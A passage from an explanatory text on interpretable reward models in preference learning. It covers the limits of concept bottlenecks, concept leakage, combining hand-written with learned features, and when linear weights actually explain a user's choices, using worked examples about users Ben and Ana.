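This does not show that a bottleneck leaves accuracy unchanged, because Laguna and colleagues computed the overall preferences as a weighted sum of the ten concept labels. No preference could depend on anything outside those labels, as Ben's liking for jokes does. A fair test would compare the bottleneck with an unrestricted model on choices that people made themselves.

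A score may also measure more than the quality it is named for. Laguna and colleagues train the scores to predict both the concept labels and the overall preferences. The readability score could then pick up some information about humour if that helped predict preferences, a problem known as leakage. The weight on readability would no longer show how much people value readable text.

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe a related failure in image classifiers. If the concept scores are weighted sums of an embedding and the prediction is a weighted sum of the scores, then the prediction is also a weighted sum of the embedding. With enough concepts, the model can make the same predictions whatever the concepts are called. Tapli and colleagues prevent this by inserting a non-linear layer between the concepts and the prediction. Ten concepts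 restrict a reward much more than hundreds would, but developers still need to check each score against new judgements of the quality it is named after.

### Adding hand-written features to learned ones

Developers can avoid losing accuracy to a bottleneck by adding named features to an unrestricted model. Katz and colleagues kept their four hand-coded driving features partly so the reward would stay readable, and the learned feature improved predictions for most drivers. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes a similar approach for text. It trains a reward model with no hand-written features, with one at a time, and with all of them, then compares how well each version separates preferred responses from rejected ones.

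The comparison measures how much a feature adds to the model, which may differ from how much users care about it. If the text model already detects formality, adding a formality feature will hardly improve predictions, even for a user who cares mostly about formality. The weight on that feature can also mislead if the learned part of the model depends on formality too, as with the drivers whose learned features favoured turning right.

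### What linear weights explain

A reward that is a weighted sum is interpretable only if the developer knows what each feature measures. With named features, the sum explains Ben's choice of B over A. His reward for B is 1.8 higher, of which 0.6 comes from his dislike of brevity and 1.2 from his liking for formality. With learned features, the arithmetic is just as exact, but "0.6 from feature 1" doesn't explain his choice until the developer knows what feature 1 measures.

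Even the way Ben's gap splits between the two features depends on which features training produced. If they are the sum and difference of brevity and formality, the sum contributes 0 to the gap and the difference contributes all 1.8. Linear weights therefore make a learned reward easy to adapt and adjust, but they make it readable only if something else determines the features and gives them reliable names.

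To test whether Ben's reward favours jokes, a developer could have a language model add a joke to many responses, then measure how his total reward changes. This requires no labels for the features, and the same test works on Ana's reward even if her features are entirely different. More than one model should write the jokes, since the result may depend on the kind of joke each one writes.
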